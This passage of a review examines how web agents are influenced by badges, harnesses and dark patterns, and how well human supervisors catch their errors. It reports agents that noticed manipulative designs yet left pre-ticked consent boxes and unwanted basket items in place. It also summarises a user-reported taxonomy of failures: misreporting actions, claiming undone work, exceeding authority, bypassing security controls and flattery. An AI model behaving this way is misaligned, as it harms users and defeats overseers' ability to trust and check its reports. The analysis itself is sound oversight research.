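| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
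| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

The differences were statistically significant for every agent except Operator. That exception is weak evidence that Operator resists badges, because its average still fell by nearly two standard deviations under preference prompts. This is a large effect, and the test may have had too few runs to confirm it.

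The study also compared six tasks that had badges with eight different tasks that did not, and the six may have needed fewer steps even without badges. Badges were still associated with shorter runs in a regression that controlled for the model and the type of task, but tasks of the same type can still differ in length.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, give cleaner evidence that such cues affect choices, because they varied the cue and kept the shop the same. They ran 3,600 simulated shoppers on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each shopper bought groceries for a meal with friends by choosing between two products in each of six categories. In one condition the site had already selected one of the products, and in another it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction.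 They varied which product received the cue, so agents would choose the cued product half the time if the cue had no effect. With reasoning switched off, the agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time and chose the labelled one about 96% of the time.

Nobody had told these agents what the shopper valued, so following the label was not necessarily a mistake. A user with no other wishes might want the product that satisfied most customers. The result is more worrying for users who would prefer the other product because of their values, a case the study did not test. Deliberately deceptive designs are a further problem and have been studied separately.

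### Are longer runs better aligned?

Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that aligned runs took 1.77 more steps on average than misaligned ones. Partially aligned runs did not differ significantly from either group. The researchers suggest that agents may need to deliberate longer to behave in an aligned way, but say this needs more research.

The relationship is weaker than their paper suggests. They report an effect size, eta-squared, of 0.13, meaning that the alignment labels would account for 13% of the variation in step count. But eta-squared follows directly from the test result they give, $F(2,424) = 6.53$:

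$$\eta^2 = \frac{2 \times 6.53}{2 \times 6.53 + 424} = \frac{13.06}{437.06} \approx 0.03$$

The labels therefore account for about 3% of the variation. The 424 degrees of freedom imply that the test covered all 427 runs, including the 55 baseline runs, in which the agent had no stated value to follow.

The correlation could also arise without longer runs causing better choices. Applying a filter for organic food adds a step and also counts as evidence of alignment. Badges may both shorten a run and draw the agent towards the wrong item. Values may also be easier to satisfy on tasks that need more steps. A stronger test would use the same task and value each time and make the agent look at a set number of extra options before choosing.

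Halimeh and colleagues varied how much agents reasoned, but not how many actions they took. Switching from no reasoning to high reasoning reduced how often agents kept the preselected product from about 92% to 86%, but raised how often they followed the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping 84% of preselected products to 48%, close to chance. Extra reasoning seems to help with some influences and not others, so developers can't assume that it will make an agent serve its user better.

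### Can all users steer an agent equally well?

Prompt steerability is the degree to which stating a value in the prompt leads to actions consistent with that value. Gebreegziabher and colleagues want evaluations to measure it and check whether users with different values can steer an agent equally well. Someone who wants to compare several options and puts quality above price should be able to direct the agent as effectively as a frugal user.

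Web agents probably serve some users better than others. A frugal user already benefits from the agent's default and may get a suitable product without asking. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on language models as consumers, cites evidence that models follow a persona less consistently when its preferences are uncommon. The users who most need to steer an agent may therefore have the most difficulty doing so.

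Researchers already have measures of steerability for text. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) uses the share of a model's statements that support the stance it was told to take. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) divides the model's change from its baseline by the range over which prompts can move it. The second measure can be negative, because a prompt sometimes moves a model in the wrong direction.

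A simple version for web agents could combine the two. For a value $v$, let $b_v$ be the share of baseline runs that end in a choice suited to someone with that value, and $s_v$ the share when the user states it. The share of the possible improvement that the user achieves by stating it is

$$g_v = \frac{s_v - b_v}{1 - b_v}$$

Suppose evaluators run a hotel-booking agent 20 times in each condition. For a frugal traveller, it books a suitable room in 14 baseline runs and in 18 runs when she says she is frugal. For a traveller who values quiet, it books a suitable room in 2 baseline runs and in 11 runs when she says she values quiet. $g_v$ is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, for the first traveller and 0.45/0.90, or 0.50, for the second.

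Stating a value changed more bookings for the quiet traveller than for the frugal one, but the quiet traveller still got a suitable room only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for the frugal traveller. Evaluators should therefore report $s_v$ alongside $g_v$, since an agent could respond equally to both travellers and still serve one of them much worse.

The test would need a similar number of suitable options for each value, placed in varied positions on the page. Otherwise, agents could seem hard to steer towards a value only because the site had few options that matched it. Evaluators could also give agents opposite instructions, as Cherep and colleagues did when they described some users as "on a tight budget" and others as willing to pay more for a better product. People who hold each value should judge the agents' choices.

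It would also need many runs. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' 220 value runs average about nine for each combination of agent and value, spread over different tasks, which is too few to tell whether a particular agent serves frugal users better than traditional ones.

An agent may follow a user's stated preference and still be influenced by other factors. When Allouah and colleagues told an agent that the user was price-sensitive, it gave more weight to price, but a product's position still affected its choices. Telling it to ignore position made no significant difference.

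### How the software around the model changes its choices

A model's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and carries out its actions. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness affects behaviour. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, covering 332 values from 28 psychological inventories. Each task puts two values in conflict without stating the conflict. Agents operate these environments through software tools, whereas Gebreegziabher and colleagues' agents used web pages.

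Each task comes with two model trajectories, one favouring each value. Psychologists checked and repaired the tasks. A language model scores the agent's trajectory 0, 1 or 2 on each of a list of behaviours, and a weighted average of these scores measures how strongly the agent acted on a value. To rank the values, the researchers treat each task as a contest between two of them. They estimate a strength $\theta$ for every value, so that value $v$ beats value $u$ with probability $\theta_v/(\theta_v + \theta_u)$. A value with three times the strength of another would win 75% of their contests.

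Dong and colleagues first ran 14 models in the same simple harness and found that the models had broadly similar priorities. In an inventory of 14 everyday values, 13 of the models ranked privacy last or second to last. Conformity ranked near the bottom of an inventory of basic values, although Gebreegziabher and colleagues had found that shopping agents were conformist by default. These findings are compatible because buying a bestseller is very different from giving up another goal to obey a social norm.

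The researchers then put three of the models into other harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw). Scores typically lie between about 2 and 9, and changing the harness while keeping the same model moved 74% of the scores they compared by more than one point and 26% by more than two. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the simple harness and second in OpenClaw. The effects also depended on the model. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29, but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

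Dong and colleagues say that these shifts are as large as the differences between model families, but they measure the two differently. The harness shifts are for single values, while the differences between families, 0.33 to 1.25 points, are between scores averaged over a whole inventory. High and low scores cancel out in an average, so the families will look more alike than they are. On purity alone, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 7.85 and Grok 4.20 scored 3.27. The harness clearly affects an agent's behaviour, but the study does not establish that it matters as much as the model.

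Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran three models in Browser-use but tested Operator as a separate product, so any difference in how Operator responded to badges could come from its software as well as its model.

Dong and colleagues also tried to steer the three models towards a chosen ranking of five moral values. Stating the ranking in a prompt put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, little better than the average of 1 expected from a random order. A skill, which is a packaged set of instructions that a harness loads, put an average of 3.7 in the right place. This advantage may come partly from the harness, because the prompts and skills ran in different harnesses and the figure for skills uses the best harness for each model.

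Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked their agents to follow only one value, which is much easier than ranking five conflicting ones. Real users will probably ask for something in between. The traveller to Porto wants a quiet room, a refundable rate and a price below €120. If no room offers all three, the agent has to know which she would give up first.

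## Does watching a web agent protect users on manipulative websites?

Some websites use dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. For example, a site may pre-tick a box consenting to personalised advertising, so anyone who clicks straight through shares their data. A shop may add an unrequested second pack of paper towels to the basket at checkout. An agent can finish its task on either site and still leave its user worse off. Ordinary promotional badges are different because they can influence an agent without deceiving anyone.

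Makers of web agents often count on users to notice manipulation and stop the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested whether users do this by comparing agents alone, people alone, and people supervising an agent on the same 16 websites.

### What the agents did alone

The researchers modelled the websites on popular shops, social networks and video services, and built one dark pattern into each. They tested six agents. Four combined Browser-use with a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the other two were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. Every agent had permission to abandon its task, since a person who dislikes a website can leave.

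The researchers scored avoidance and awareness separately. An agent counted as avoiding a pattern if its actions protected the user from it, for example by unticking the advertising box. It counted as aware of a pattern if it recognised the manipulation in its written reasoning.

Agents often avoided patterns without recognising them. All six agents avoided products with countdown timers, low-stock warnings and claims of popularity, but none recognised more than six of the 16 patterns, and most recognised three or four. An agent could avoid a countdown timer just by buying a product without one, and agents tended to take the first or cheapest option. GPT-4o avoided a product with an emotional slogan because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price". If the site had put the slogan on that item, GPT-4o might well have bought it.

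Agents also fell for patterns they had noticed. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 saw that the advertising box was already ticked and left it ticked. Claude 3.7 saw the duplicate paper towels in the basket and checked out anyway. The researchers conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user, especially when protection takes extra steps. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence for this conclusion, because an agent may notice a pattern without mentioning it. Operator gave its reasons only when the researchers asked after the task.

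Only the two commercial products stopped to ask the user before sensitive steps such as accepting terms of service. Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns by itself and stopped to ask in the other five.

### What changed when people supervised

The table shows how often the 22 participants avoided eight of the patterns when working alone and when supervising recordings of Operator, along with Operator's own results.

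| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default (pre-ticked consent box) | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Trick question (confusingly worded consent box) | 45% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure (subscribing means sharing data) | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
| Hidden information (data-sharing clause deep in the terms) | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
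| Forced registration (account needed to comment) | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |
| Hiding information (extra item in the basket) | 70% | 100% | Avoided |
| Bait and switch (advert disguised as a search result) | 70% | 92% | Avoided |
| Social proof (claim that many people bought the item) | 100% | 91% | Avoided |

People struggled with the trick question, which began, "Do not leave this box unchecked if you would not like to avoid consenting", and went on to mention sharing data for advertising. Those working alone mostly failed because they skimmed the page or acted out of habit. Several accepted forced registration because they were used to it from other sites. People working alone were better at noticing when the result didn't match what they wanted, and 70% removed the extra paper towels.

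Participants avoided the manipulative pattern more often when supervising an agent in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although the researchers say that supervision helped in 14. In the four tasks with equal results, everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions, so supervision could not improve the result. Averaged over the 16 patterns, avoidance rose from 72% to 85% with supervision. In a Northeastern University news article, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, Tran reported that people fell for the patterns more often when supervising, which contradicts the published results.

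Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. The percentages for the bad default are consistent with 4 of 12 people working alone and 8 of 10 supervising, which give 95% Wilson intervals of roughly 14% to 61% and 49% to 94%. The drop for forced registration was probably from 4 of 10 people to 3 of 12, too small a difference to show that supervision did harm. The general improvement is more convincing than the result for any one pattern.

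### Did the supervisor help, or the agent?

Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. If the recordings matched its earlier behaviour, supervisors could avoid 11 of the patterns just by letting the video play. People working alone avoided those patterns 90% of the time, compared with 98% for supervisors, and this difference accounts for just under half of the overall improvement.

The rest came from the five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask. In these tasks, supervisors avoided the pattern 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Operator and the supervisor both deserve some credit, because Operator raised the issue and the person made the decision.

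Whether supervisors improved on Operator depends on how one counts its pauses. The researchers treated a pause as a safe way to end the task because it hands control back to the user. By that standard, Operator avoided all 16 patterns, and adding a supervisor worsened the result. If only patterns avoided without help count, Operator avoided 69%, and supervisors improved on that by 16 percentage points. Neither comparison is quite fair, because an agent that waits indefinitely for an answer is safe but not very useful, and the paper reports only one outcome for Operator on each pattern.

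Much of the success of supervised runs also came from the agent, according to the researchers' notes. They recorded 20 cases in which the agent's choice matched what the participant wanted, and 17 in which the participant missed the pattern because of the pace of the recording or the limited view. In only nine cases did the participant disagree with the agent's choice and want to correct it. Disagreeing with the agent sometimes made the result worse. One participant preferred a different product because it seemed popular, which may explain the small loss on social proof.

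The recordings can't show whether a supervisor would protect a user from an agent that had fallen for a trick. The researchers chose Operator, the strongest of the six agents, so that supervision would not look good merely because it corrected a weak one. This was sensible, but it removed most of the errors a supervisor is there to catch. Showing participants GPT-4o misreading the trick question would have tested their vigilance better. Participants also couldn't correct a mistake, only object to it.

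### Avoiding harm by stopping the task

The researchers instead attribute the improvement to supervisors' caution, saying that they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. For example, some objected when the agent accepted the terms and conditions without scrolling to the end. By rejecting the run, they also avoided the data-sharing clause in those terms, even if they never knew it was there. Supervisors can therefore protect themselves by noticing careless behaviour, which may be easier than recognising a manipulative design.

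However, the avoidance rate doesn't count what users lose by stopping the agent. In the tasks with forced registration, forced disclosure and hidden information, participants could avoid the pattern only by skipping the task. Someone who rejected every run would have scored perfectly on all three without posting a comment or subscribing to anything. Every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study can't show how often cautious supervisors would wrongly stop an agent on an honest site.

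Users also don't always want to avoid manipulative designs. Some participants who worked alone said they didn't mind the data sharing, and one was willing to trade privacy for a free service. The study counted these choices as failures. They may have been reasonable for those people, although the personal details were fictional.

### How supervising narrowed attention

Although supervisors avoided more patterns, they noticed fewer of them. After each task, participants read a definition of deceptive design and said whether they had seen any. They answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone.

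The researchers attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Two others inspected only the tab it had opened and missed the confusing range of options in the other tabs. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

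This also makes it harder for users to notice a mismatch with their own preferences. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but after going back to the website, thought the bags might be too small and said they would not have chosen them. If the traveller to Porto saw only the room her agent had picked, she might not find out about the quieter one that would have made her reconsider.

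Participants also had to divide their attention between a panel that showed the agent's plan in text and another that showed its actions in the browser. Eight participants described switching between the two, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. The panels showed what the agent was doing but not why, so 13 participants had to guess at its reasons. One assumed that it had bought the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons left participants less time to examine the website.

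The study probably overstates how much supervision itself reduces awareness. Operator avoided many of the patterns, which left fewer for supervisors to notice, and supervisors watching a recording couldn't scroll down or open another tab. Supervisors of a live agent could look around, but they would have to decide to do so before the agent moved on.

### Are people better than agents at avoiding manipulation?

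A supervisor is most useful if they notice what the agent misses. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) compared agents and people on a much larger set of 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real sites. Each generated site had a clean version without the dark pattern. On the clean versions, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the harmful outcome, so the patterns caused the failures on the manipulative versions.

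On the generated sites, dark patterns worked on the six agents in 60% to 79% of runs, averaging 71%. They worked on people recruited through Prolific in 31% of attempts. The success rate was below 70% for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 on the generated sites, and on the archived sites it exceeded 70% only for GPT-4o. The figure in the paper's summary, over 70% of tasks, therefore doesn't hold for every agent.

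The gap between agents and people was largest for social proof, which worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. It was much smaller for sneaking, which includes pre-ticked extras and unrequested items in the basket. Sneaking worked on people 55% of the time and on agents 50% to 86% of the time.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites and found that people and agents were both especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information.

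Such shared weaknesses limit how much protection a supervisor can provide. If a supervisor misses tricks as often as people working alone do, and independently of the agent, a pattern that works on 71% of agent runs and 31% of people would get past both $0.71 \times 0.31 = 22\%$ of the time. For sneaking with Claude Sonnet 4, the agent that fell for it most often, the figure would be $0.86 \times 0.55 = 47\%$. The true rates could be higher, because the same confusing page may mislead both, and because supervisors may see less of the page than people working alone.

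The agents in Cuvin and colleagues' *DECEPTICON* appear far more vulnerable than those in the earlier *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, but the rates are not directly comparable. *DECEPTICON* ran each agent ten times on every task, while the earlier study reported one outcome for each of 16 tasks. The basic agents in *DECEPTICON* could not ask the user a question, so they couldn't be credited for pausing as Operator was. *DECEPTICON* also required that every trap be avoidable by someone who still completed the task, but three of the earlier study's traps forced people to give up on the task.

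The placement of the cues may matter too. All six agents in the earlier study avoided the product with a social-proof claim, but perhaps they would have chosen another product anyway. A single task can't show whether they resisted the claim.

### Do larger models resist manipulation better?

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns worked more often on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, the patterns' success rate rose from 44% with the smallest to 74% with the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 39% with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens to 71% with 16,384. For OpenAI's o3, it rose only from 67% at low reasoning effort to 70% at high.

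One run suggests how longer reasoning could do harm. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and bought another model. With a large budget, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible sign of a worthwhile product, and bought the promoted fryer.

But a weak agent can also avoid a dark pattern by failing before it reaches it. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of tasks, and the pattern worked in 44% of its runs, so at least 44% of its runs ended in neither outcome. Of the runs that ended in at least one of these outcomes, the pattern worked in at least 79% ($43.8/55.5$). The same calculation for the largest model gives at least 74%. The larger model may therefore be no easier to manipulate once it gets far enough to encounter the pattern.

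*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found a similar link between competence and susceptibility to dark patterns. The two agents that fell for the most patterns, Skyvern and Browser-use, also had some of the highest task completion rates. To find out how less capable agents avoided the patterns, the researchers reviewed recordings of runs that had avoided the pattern but failed the task. More capable models aren't always more vulnerable, though. In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns worked on GPT-5 in 71% of runs, compared with 79% for the older GPT-4o.

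Warning the agent helps only partly. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents a description of common dark patterns, which reduced the patterns' success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling the agent which type of pattern was on the site, and how to avoid it, reduced the rate by 29 points. Even then, the patterns worked in 39% to 50% of runs. This test assumed that a detector had identified the pattern correctly, but the detectors they tested found it in only 63% to 73% of tasks.

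### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models still fall for dark patterns. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested agents running GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In TrickyArena, a set of simulated websites, single dark patterns worked on their main GPT-5.6-Luna agent in 29.5% of tasks when it had no defence, compared with an average of 41% for six earlier agents. Newer models may therefore be harder to manipulate, although the software around the model also differed. When a site combined several dark patterns, at least one worked in 54.4% of runs. This is a concern for everyday use because real sites often combine patterns, while the studies of supervision and of larger models tested one at a time.

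The undefended agent completed 80.7% of the single-pattern tasks, but only 60.2% without falling for the pattern. A benchmark that checked only for completion would have counted about a fifth of all runs as successes even though the manipulation had worked.

Yang and colleagues also point out that an agent can cause harm by taking a correct action at the wrong time. Suppose a shop has added a warranty to the basket. Clicking "Checkout" is the correct next step for the purchase, but it also buys the warranty. A supervisor who follows the agent's clicks may see nothing wrong, because every click fits the task, and would have to check the basket to catch the problem.

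Their defence, Veer, does this automatically. Before the agent acts, it compares the state of the page with what the user authorised, and removes the warranty if necessary. Veer reduced the success rate of dark patterns from 29.5% to 4.5% on sites with one pattern, and from 54.4% to 14.7% on sites with several. Task completion rose slightly on both kinds of site. No person supervised these agents, so the study can't show whether Veer would work better than an attentive user, or whether the two would catch different problems.

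The tests also show that a defence that works mostly by stopping the agent can leave most tasks unfinished. On WebDecept, a set of deceptive shopping tasks, another defence called VIGIL reduced the patterns' success rate from 37.5% to 9.5%, but the agent completed only 10.2% of its tasks, compared with 47.6% without a defence. Studies of human supervisors should also report how often tasks are completed safely, since people who reject most of an agent's work could achieve an equally high avoidance rate.

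## Why do people approve faulty agent work, and can they tell?

Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. Supervision then gives little protection, but a supervisor who rejects most of the agent's work loses the benefit of delegating. Overreliance matters because many systems have a person as their main check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research by Pan and colleagues on 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

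Psychologists studied this problem long before web agents existed, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants. They proposed several explanations, which researchers can now test on people who supervise agents.

### Explanations from older automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that companies automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Operators also get out of practice and lose track of what the system is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for its state. A user who comes back to check a booking an agent has made has had no such preparation. If Bainbridge was right, people who know a task well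 should catch more errors than people who have mostly watched a machine do it.

Complacency is a different problem, in which people don't check often enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions for it: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and misses a failure as a result. A missed error alone doesn't show complacency, because the person may have checked and still not seen it. Researchers have to record how often people check, and see whether they check less often after a run of correct results or when something else needs their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention.

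Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, can affect people even when they are paying attention. Researchers can test for it by having the system give wrong advice and seeing whether people follow it despite evidence to the contrary. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated automation bias from complacency by studying the first failure after a period of correct performance. They used incorrect advice to test automation bias and missing advice to test complacency. For the traveller, incorrect advice would be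 her agent saying that a non-refundable room had free cancellation, and missing advice would be the agent failing to give its usual warning that a room was non-refundable.

Human oversight can still be useful despite these problems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught automated errors.

### Checking code that looked correct

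*Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues' study of hidden coding defects, shows how people miss an agent's errors. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when a task was unimportant, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

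In the experiment's six short coding tasks, each of the 36 participants received two correct results, two that passed the supplied checks but contained silent errors, and two that visibly failed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

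The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident participants felt and how thoroughly they thought they had checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. They recognised another four but failed to fix them, so they detected about 45%.

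Few participants simply accepted the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often it could not have revealed the error. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What participants did | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
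| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed it.

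Some participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests. This can work if the user understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, the user is relying on the agent to work out where it might have gone wrong.

Complacency could explain the six cases in which participants relied on the supplied checks, but most people who missed an error had looked for one. Reminding them to check would probably not have helped much, because they needed to know what to check. Automation bias may have contributed, since some participants treated a passing result as proof that the work was correct. One participant ran the example tests and the supplied checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

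### Confidence, effort and skill

Participants seldom realised that they had missed an error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed errors, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of these. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the error than when they didn't (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Confidence also had little to do with how hard the task was. In the hardest task, only one of 12 participants fixed the error, but average confidence was 4.08, higher than the 3.83 in a task where half of them succeeded.

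Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed an error and 3.49 when they missed one. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not check more than others, so the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding an error may have made them feel they had been thorough.

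Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. Time also poorly predicted which errors people would catch. The refund task had the highest success rate, 75%, and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes.

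When participants fixed an error, they spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. This fits the researchers' point that inactive users may be reading carefully. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate success.

Programming skill predicted success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need to be good at the task. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated work to them were no more thorough or successful than others.

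Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent errors in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of the time), but they recognised the error more often, in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. Their checks also seemed to become more relevant, although that change was not statistically significant.

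The researchers showed everyone their results between rounds, so feedback may have helped. Practice and suspicion may have helped too, since one participant said that failing a task made them think there might be a trap. The study had no group without feedback, so we can't separate these causes. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether people became better at spotting errors or just readier to suspect them. In everyday use, feedback may come too late, as it would for the traveller to Porto, who won't learn about the bar until March.

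### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to check more closely after seeing the agent fail, but overall they found no such effect. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is imperfect because everyone in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

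However, the timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. (These figures add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, which doesn't quite match the 40% above.) A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent, as research on complacency would predict.

The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six. Even if every result were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals would run from 31% to 69% for the immediate errors and from 2% to 38% for the delayed ones. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test, which compared participants (p = 0.046), and it remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But if participants had fixed one more of the 11 delayed errors, a simple comparison between tasks would give a p-value of about 0.14.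 The researchers call the result suggestive.

A larger study could vary the number of correct tasks between the visible failure and the silent error. If the effect is real, a warning would help most just before the decision the user needs to examine.

### From code to bookings

Web agents also produce signs of success that prove little. A confirmation email shows only that the traveller has a reservation, much as passing the supplied checks showed only that the code basically worked. She could reread the dates and price and still miss the bar, because the evidence is in the guest reviews. Overconfidence also occurs outside coding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new display made people more confident in their verdicts on a research agent's answers, but not meaningfully more accurate.

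The 39% success rate is less likely to carry over to web users, who may find some errors more easily because reading a hotel listing doesn't require programming skill. The useful expertise would be knowledge of the purchase, such as how cancellation terms work. Users also know their own lives better than participants knew an invented set of requirements.

In other ways, web users have a harder job. Participants had the requirements in writing, whereas the traveller may not think about noise until she reads about it in a review. They could test the code repeatedly before handing it in, but she may get only one chance to check the agent's choice before it pays. She may also never see the page with the evidence, since people supervising a web agent tend to focus on the items it selects.

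The stakes could affect the result in either direction. One participant said the coding tasks felt unimportant and so deserved less effort. The traveller might check an expensive booking more carefully, but she might also be doing something else while the agent works.

### Which failures do users expect to notice?

Laboratory studies test errors that researchers choose. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, instead collected complaints from everyday users. They analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, to find delegation failures, in which an agent doesn't carry out a task the way the user expected. An agent can fail in this way and still complete the task. The researchers excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough.

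They developed the categories by reading posts and using a language model to look for types they had missed. A language model then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of its labels were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
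|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | Runs without progress, wastes time or money, or stops early | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | Departs from instructions or the expected plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Misreports its actions, tools, files or sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Exceeds its authority, or asks when it should proceed | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | Flatters, agrees too readily or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
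| Exposure of information | Reveals information to people or tools that shouldn't have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Appears to succeed while missing the purpose of the task | 1.9% |

The shares don't show how common each failure is, because people choose what to post and can report only what they notice. Most of the communities were about coding or building AI systems, so the list may leave out problems specific to shopping and travel.

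Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across categories, the more serious people rated a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (rank correlation −0.61).

The failures that people rated as serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, giving other agents too much authority and claiming to have done things that never happened. For example, the traveller's agent might say it has requested a quiet room when it never sent the message. She would have to contact the hotel to find out, because the agent's account would look complete.

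Social failures seem easier to spot. Fifteen of the 17 people who rated excessive agreement had experienced it, compared with five of 17 for bypassed security controls and one of 14 for exposed information. The researchers suggest that users can see social failures directly in an agent's replies, while other failures may happen out of sight. People may report few security failures partly because they don't notice them.

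These ratings are weaker evidence than measured detection rates. Participants may have judged some failures to be serious because they seemed hard to notice, which would produce the same correlation. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Experience may make people more alert, but the difference could also arise because people who missed a failure would not have reported experiencing it. In the coding study, general experience with agents did not help people find errors, which gives some reason to doubt that experience makes them more alert.

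Users often responded to misrepresentation by saying they would check the agent's work by hand. One user, whose agent had gone beyond its task, now always reviewed the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. These checks are sensible because they don't rely on the agent's own account, but the coding study shows that people can review the code itself and still miss the problem.

### Do people miss more errors as errors become rarer?

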